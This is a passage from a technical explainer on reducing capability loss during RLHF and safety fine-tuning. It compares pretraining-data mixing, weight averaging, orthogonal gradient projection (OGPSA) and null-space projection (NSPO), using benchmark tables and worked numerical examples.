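| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, with worked examples | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP, with worked examples | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
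| French to English, with worked examples | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| QuAC, with worked examples | 45.38 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| WSC, with worked examples | 79.8 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| HellaSwag, with worked examples | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |

With worked examples in the prompt, mixing in pretraining text recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. Without examples, all three scores stayed below GPT-3's, and DROP barely recovered. The supervised model had already scored only 15.79 on DROP without examples, so most of that loss probably came from supervised training to follow instructions. That training can also change the style of a model's answers, and more pretraining text would not necessarily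 correct this.

The mix also reversed some of PPO's gains. On TruthfulQA, the largest model's share of true and informative answers fell from 75.2% with plain PPO to 68.9% with the mix, still far above GPT-3's share. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's share fell from 52.4% to 28.5%, erasing most of the improvement over GPT-3's 19.3%. One likely reason is that web text repeats the misconceptions the test covers.

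The pretraining mix also doesn't prevent forgetting indefinitely. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model for twice as long, its reading scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below.

The InstructGPT reward favoured helpfulness, so these runs do not show whether mixing in pretraining data would weaken a model's refusals. Developers also need the original pretraining data, which the makers of many open models do not release.

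### Averaging the weights

A cheaper remedy leaves training alone and changes the model afterwards. Lin and colleagues kept a copy of the model from just before RLHF and calculated, for each weight,

averaged weight = (1 − α) × weight before RLHF + α × weight after RLHF

If a weight rose from 0.50 to 0.60 during RLHF and α is 0.2, the averaged weight is 0.52. The calculation takes almost no computing power, and a developer can try many values of α on a finished model.

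Most of the experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B and rejection sampling, with PPO and DPO as checks. Averaging gave a better balance between reward and retained ability than nearly every alternative, including stopping early, LoRA (which trains only a small set of added parameters) and penalising changes to the weights.

The researchers explain this with a simplified classifier that relies on many weak clues, each of which sometimes fails. Two models trained for similar tasks may rely on different clues. If each uses n clues and they share n₀ of them, the averaged model's accuracy depends on

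√2 × (1 − p) × n / √(n + n₀)

where p is the chance that a clue fails. For a single model the corresponding quantity is (1 − p) × √n, and higher values mean better accuracy. If the two models share no clues, the averaged model does as well as a single model with 2n clues. If they share all of them, averaging adds nothing. When the tasks have nothing in common, averaging doesn't help either task.

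The early layers of a language model handle basic features that most tasks need, such as the meanings of words, so the theory predicts that averaging should help most there. Lin and colleagues divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three groups and averaged one group at a time. Averaging only the first eight layers raised both the reward and the ability scores, and the same happened with models trained by PPO and DPO. This fits the prediction, though it is unclear how far a theory of simple classifiers explains the result.

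This led to a version with a separate ratio for each group of layers:

averaged weight in group k = (1 − αₖ) × weight before RLHF + αₖ × weight after RLHF

The software keeps the mean of the ratios at a chosen α and searches for the combination of ratios that makes the RLHF model's own high-reward answers most probable. It uses about 2,000 such answers and needs no examples of the abilities to be preserved. Three groups worked slightly better than six or nine, probably because more ratios let the search fit the reward too closely.

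The method produced small gains on Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO. With a mean ratio of 0.2, the model's win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, its reading score from 37.47 to 38.93, and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23.

Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2, which they found reduced the loss of ability without lowering the reward. Under their formula, this ratio keeps only a fifth of the change RLHF made. So small a share probably won't always preserve the full benefit, so developers should test several ratios.

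They also compared averaging with replay, which mixes old training data into the new training. They chose OpenLLaMA partly because its pretraining data is public, and they replayed up to four times as much of that data as there was RLHF data. Replay did better on reading comprehension, but averaging did better on common-sense questions and translation. Even the largest replay set, 1.6 billion tokens, was only about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens, so it may have included few examples of some abilities.

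This is compatible with the success of replay in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues showed that replaying pretraining text worked better than plain PPO or a stronger KL penalty, but they did not compare it with averaging the models from before and after RLHF. The two projects also had similar results across tasks. Replay worked best on reading comprehension in both, and InstructGPT's translation score remained about three points below GPT-3's.

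The two projects also used different amounts of pretraining text. InstructGPT was trained on eight pretraining examples per answer, while Lin and colleagues used at most four times as many pretraining tokens as RLHF tokens and gave the pretraining text no extra weight in the loss. Their replay runs appear to have used rejection sampling, so the same mix may perform differently in PPO.

The starting points also differ. Lin and colleagues measured losses relative to the instruction-tuned model, and averaging with that model can only recover abilities lost during RLHF. Training on pretraining text could in principle restore abilities damaged by instruction tuning.

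*The Pitfalls of Text Degeneration When Aligning LLMs Through Model Merge* tested three merging methods on sixteen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found that merging for alignment can make a model's text degenerate even when overall performance seems to improve. A developer who averages weights should therefore read the model's answers as well as its scores.

### Removing the harmful part of an update

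Averaging partly reverses every change that training made, including those that made the model safer. Gradient projection is meant to be more selective. A gradient lists how quickly a loss rises as each weight increases, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

Suppose a model has only two weights. Its gradient on general tasks is (0.6, 0.8), and its gradient on the safety loss is (1, −2). With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary safety update changes the weights by (−0.1, +0.2). The safety loss falls by about 0.5, but the general loss changes by

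0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.2 = +0.1

so the model becomes slightly worse at general tasks. Projection measures the overlap between the two gradients and subtracts it from the safety gradient:

overlap = 1 × 0.6 + (−2) × 0.8 = −1

projected gradient = (1, −2) − (−1) × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The weights now change by (−0.16, +0.12). The general loss changes by 0.6 × (−0.16) + 0.8 × 0.12 = 0, and the safety loss still falls by about 0.4. This step makes a fifth less progress on safety than it would without the subtraction, but to a first approximation the model loses no general ability. The subtraction also removes any overlap that would have helped general tasks, so the method preserves existing abilities but is not designed to improve them.

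In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues apply this rule to whole language models and call it orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). They calculate one general gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful ones, and remove both from each safety gradient. They recalculate the two general gradients every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps in DPO. They did not test the method with PPO.

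The table compares several remedies after supervised safety training of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. StrongReject measures resistance to jailbreaks, WildChat measures refusals of toxic requests from real users, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. Higher scores are better on every benchmark.

| Version | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
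| Before safety training | 56.59 | 15.80 | 1.90 | 71.07 | 67.28 |
| Safety training alone | 97.27 | 50.00 | 0.72 | 70.00 | 57.12 |
| With weight averaging | 77.34 | 31.20 | 1.43 | 70.64 | 63.96 |
| With LoRA | 96.62 | 42.60 | 0.42 | 69.07 | 51.20 |
| With 10,000 general chat examples | 71.38 | 14.40 | 3.54 | 67.43 | 58.60 |
| With OGPSA | 94.81 | 47.00 | 2.88 | 70.93 | 60.26 |

Weight averaging recovered two thirds of the loss on IFEval but removed about half of the gain in jailbreak resistance. OGPSA kept nearly all of that gain but recovered less than a third of the IFEval loss. The choice between them depends on how much safety a developer will give up to keep more general ability.

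In Sun and colleagues' experiment, replay removed most of the safety gain and lowered MMLU scores further. But they mixed in chat answers rather than pretraining text, and did so during supervised training, so the result is weak evidence about PPO-ptx.

OGPSA did better when DPO followed supervised training. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 chat model, the two stages lowered the IFEval score from 64.33 to 51.94. OGPSA brought it back to 63.96 and slightly raised jailbreak resistance, but MMLU fell from 72.14 to 70.64 with OGPSA.

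The paper's headline figure for this model exaggerates the benefit. It is the average percentage change on ten tests, which OGPSA raised from 33.98% to 42.74%. About 86% of that increase comes from SimpleQA, where the score rose from 0.53 to 3.03. This 2.5-point gain has a large effect on the average because the original model scored only 3.33. Sun and colleagues advise readers to look at the separate scores.

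The choice of general examples affects which abilities survive. After DPO training, Qwen scored 1.57 on SimpleQA without projection, 1.94 when only the direction for helpful answers was protected, and 3.17 when only the direction for truthful answers was protected. General examples can also protect abilities they don't cover. With 200 school mathematics problems as the only general data, the SimpleQA score after supervised safety training was 3.44, compared with 0.79 without projection.

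### Protecting what each layer does

Niu and colleagues presented a related method, null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), at ICLR 2026. NSPO builds on GRPO, so it comes closer than OGPSA to testing reinforcement learning for safety.

NSPO protects the outputs of the model's layers. A basic layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. The researchers run general text through the original model and collect the inputs to each layer in a matrix K. If a safety update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

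(W + Δ)K = WK + ΔK = WK

so the layer treats that text exactly as before. The arithmetic is the same as in the two-weight example. If the input is (0.6, 0.8), changing the weights by (−0.16, +0.12) leaves the output unchanged.

Updates that meet this condition lie in the null space of K. With thousands of tokens, the inputs vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so restricting updates to the exact null space would allow little learning. Niu and colleagues therefore allow updates in directions where the inputs fall below a small numerical threshold. A higher threshold allows more safety training but protects ability less.

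They calculated the protected directions once, from 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B chat models on about 11,000 safety prompts, with rewards from a safety classifier and no KL penalty. The baselines included three forms of DPO, Safe RLHF and Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO). Of these, the table shows BFPO because it preserved ability best overall. The first three rows give the percentage of harmful answers, so lower is better there.

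| Test | Llama: before | Llama: BFPO | Llama: NSPO | Qwen: before | Qwen: BFPO | Qwen: NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 4.16 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 11.33 | 0.50 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 29.73 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 34.31 | 19.54 |
| ALERT | 3.81 | 7.22 | 1.00 | 8.62 | 5.83 | 0.81 |
| MMLU | 63.79 | 63.98 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.72 | 71.74 |
| GSM8K | 75.44 | 78.32 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 83.85 | 81.96 |
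| MATH | 27.55 | 28.10 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 74.55 | 75.05 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37 | 13.13 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.36 | 24.05 |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 96.15 | 97.20 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 95.22 | 94.33 |

NSPO made both models much safer than BFPO did. The largest loss of ability was 2.9 points, for Llama on AlpacaEval, and no other score fell by more than 0.8. BFPO's ability scores were often slightly higher, but it trained on general data as well as safety data.

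Safe RLHF, the only PPO-based method in the comparison, raised Llama's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench from 7.5% to 41.3% and cut its GSM8K score from 75.4 to 51.7. The researchers ran it with the default settings of its official code. Its developers had tested it on Alpaca, a much less capable model, so this result probably reflects an unsuitable set-up more than a weakness of PPO.

Comparing NSPO with GRPO itself is more useful. GRPO without a KL penalty made the models safe but considerably lowered their general ability. Adding the penalty preserved their ability but left them much less safe than NSPO did. Niu and colleagues give the penalty's strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another, and do not report a search for the best value. Shen and colleagues found that, with a similar algorithm, a moderate penalty can prevent most of the loss of ability while reducing safety only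 slightly, so NSPO's advantage over a well-tuned penalty is uncertain.

Each NSPO training step took only 5% to 8% longer than a GRPO step without a KL penalty. It took about 21% less time than a GRPO step with the penalty, because NSPO doesn't need to run a reference model.

### What the guarantees leave out

Both projection methods have proofs, but the proofs don't cover all of a model's general ability. Sun and colleagues prove that, among all directions that leave the chosen general losses unchanged to first order, theirs reduces the safety loss fastest. "First order" means the calculation treats each loss as changing at a constant rate, but real losses curve, so the error grows with the square of the distance moved. If a step of length 0.2 raises the general loss by 0.002 through curvature, fifty such steps in the same direction raise it by 5.

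Recalculating the general gradients limits this error. Calculating them only once during DPO gave Qwen a SimpleQA score of 1.50, no better than without projection. Recalculating them every five steps raised the score to 3.35.

An update that satisfies ΔK = 0 leaves those outputs unchanged whatever its size, so NSPO's protection does not depend on a straight-line approximation in the same way. But the threshold makes this condition approximate, and the condition covers only the sampled text. Common optimisers also rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can move the final update out of the protected directions. The safety proof is weaker still, because it shows only that a sufficiently small step will not worsen the safety objective, not that the model will become safe.

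When Niu and colleagues increased their sample of general data from 500 to 2,000 examples, the models kept more ability but became less safe, because fewer directions remained for safety training. A general sample can also omit an ability that some users need, such as translation.

The evaluations of both methods may miss needless refusals. Sun and colleagues used only the harmful half of XSTest, and the main NSPO results include no test of harmless requests that look dangerous.

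### The remedies side by side

Training times are relative to the same training without the remedy. NSPO's baseline is GRPO without a KL penalty.

| Remedy | Data needed | Cost | Tested with PPO? | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining mix (PPO-ptx) | Original pretraining text, eight examples per answer | Twice the training time; smaller gains in truthfulness | Yes | 1.3 to 175 billion |
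| Weight averaging | None, only the earlier weights | Almost no computation; can give up much of the safety gain | Yes, at 3 billion | 3 to 8 billion |
| Averaging with different ratios by layer | About 2,000 high-reward answers from the trained model | A short search for the ratios | Yes, at 3 billion | 3 and 7 billion |
| Replay of general chat data | 10,000 chat examples | 2.2 times the training time; much of the safety gain lost | No, SFT and DPO | 7 and 8 billion |
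| Orthogonal gradient projection (OGPSA) | 400 general examples | 1.6 times the training time | No, SFT and DPO | 0.5 to 8 billion |
| Null-space projection (NSPO) | 1,000 general examples | 5% to 8% more time per step; slightly more memory | No, GRPO | 7 and 8 billion |
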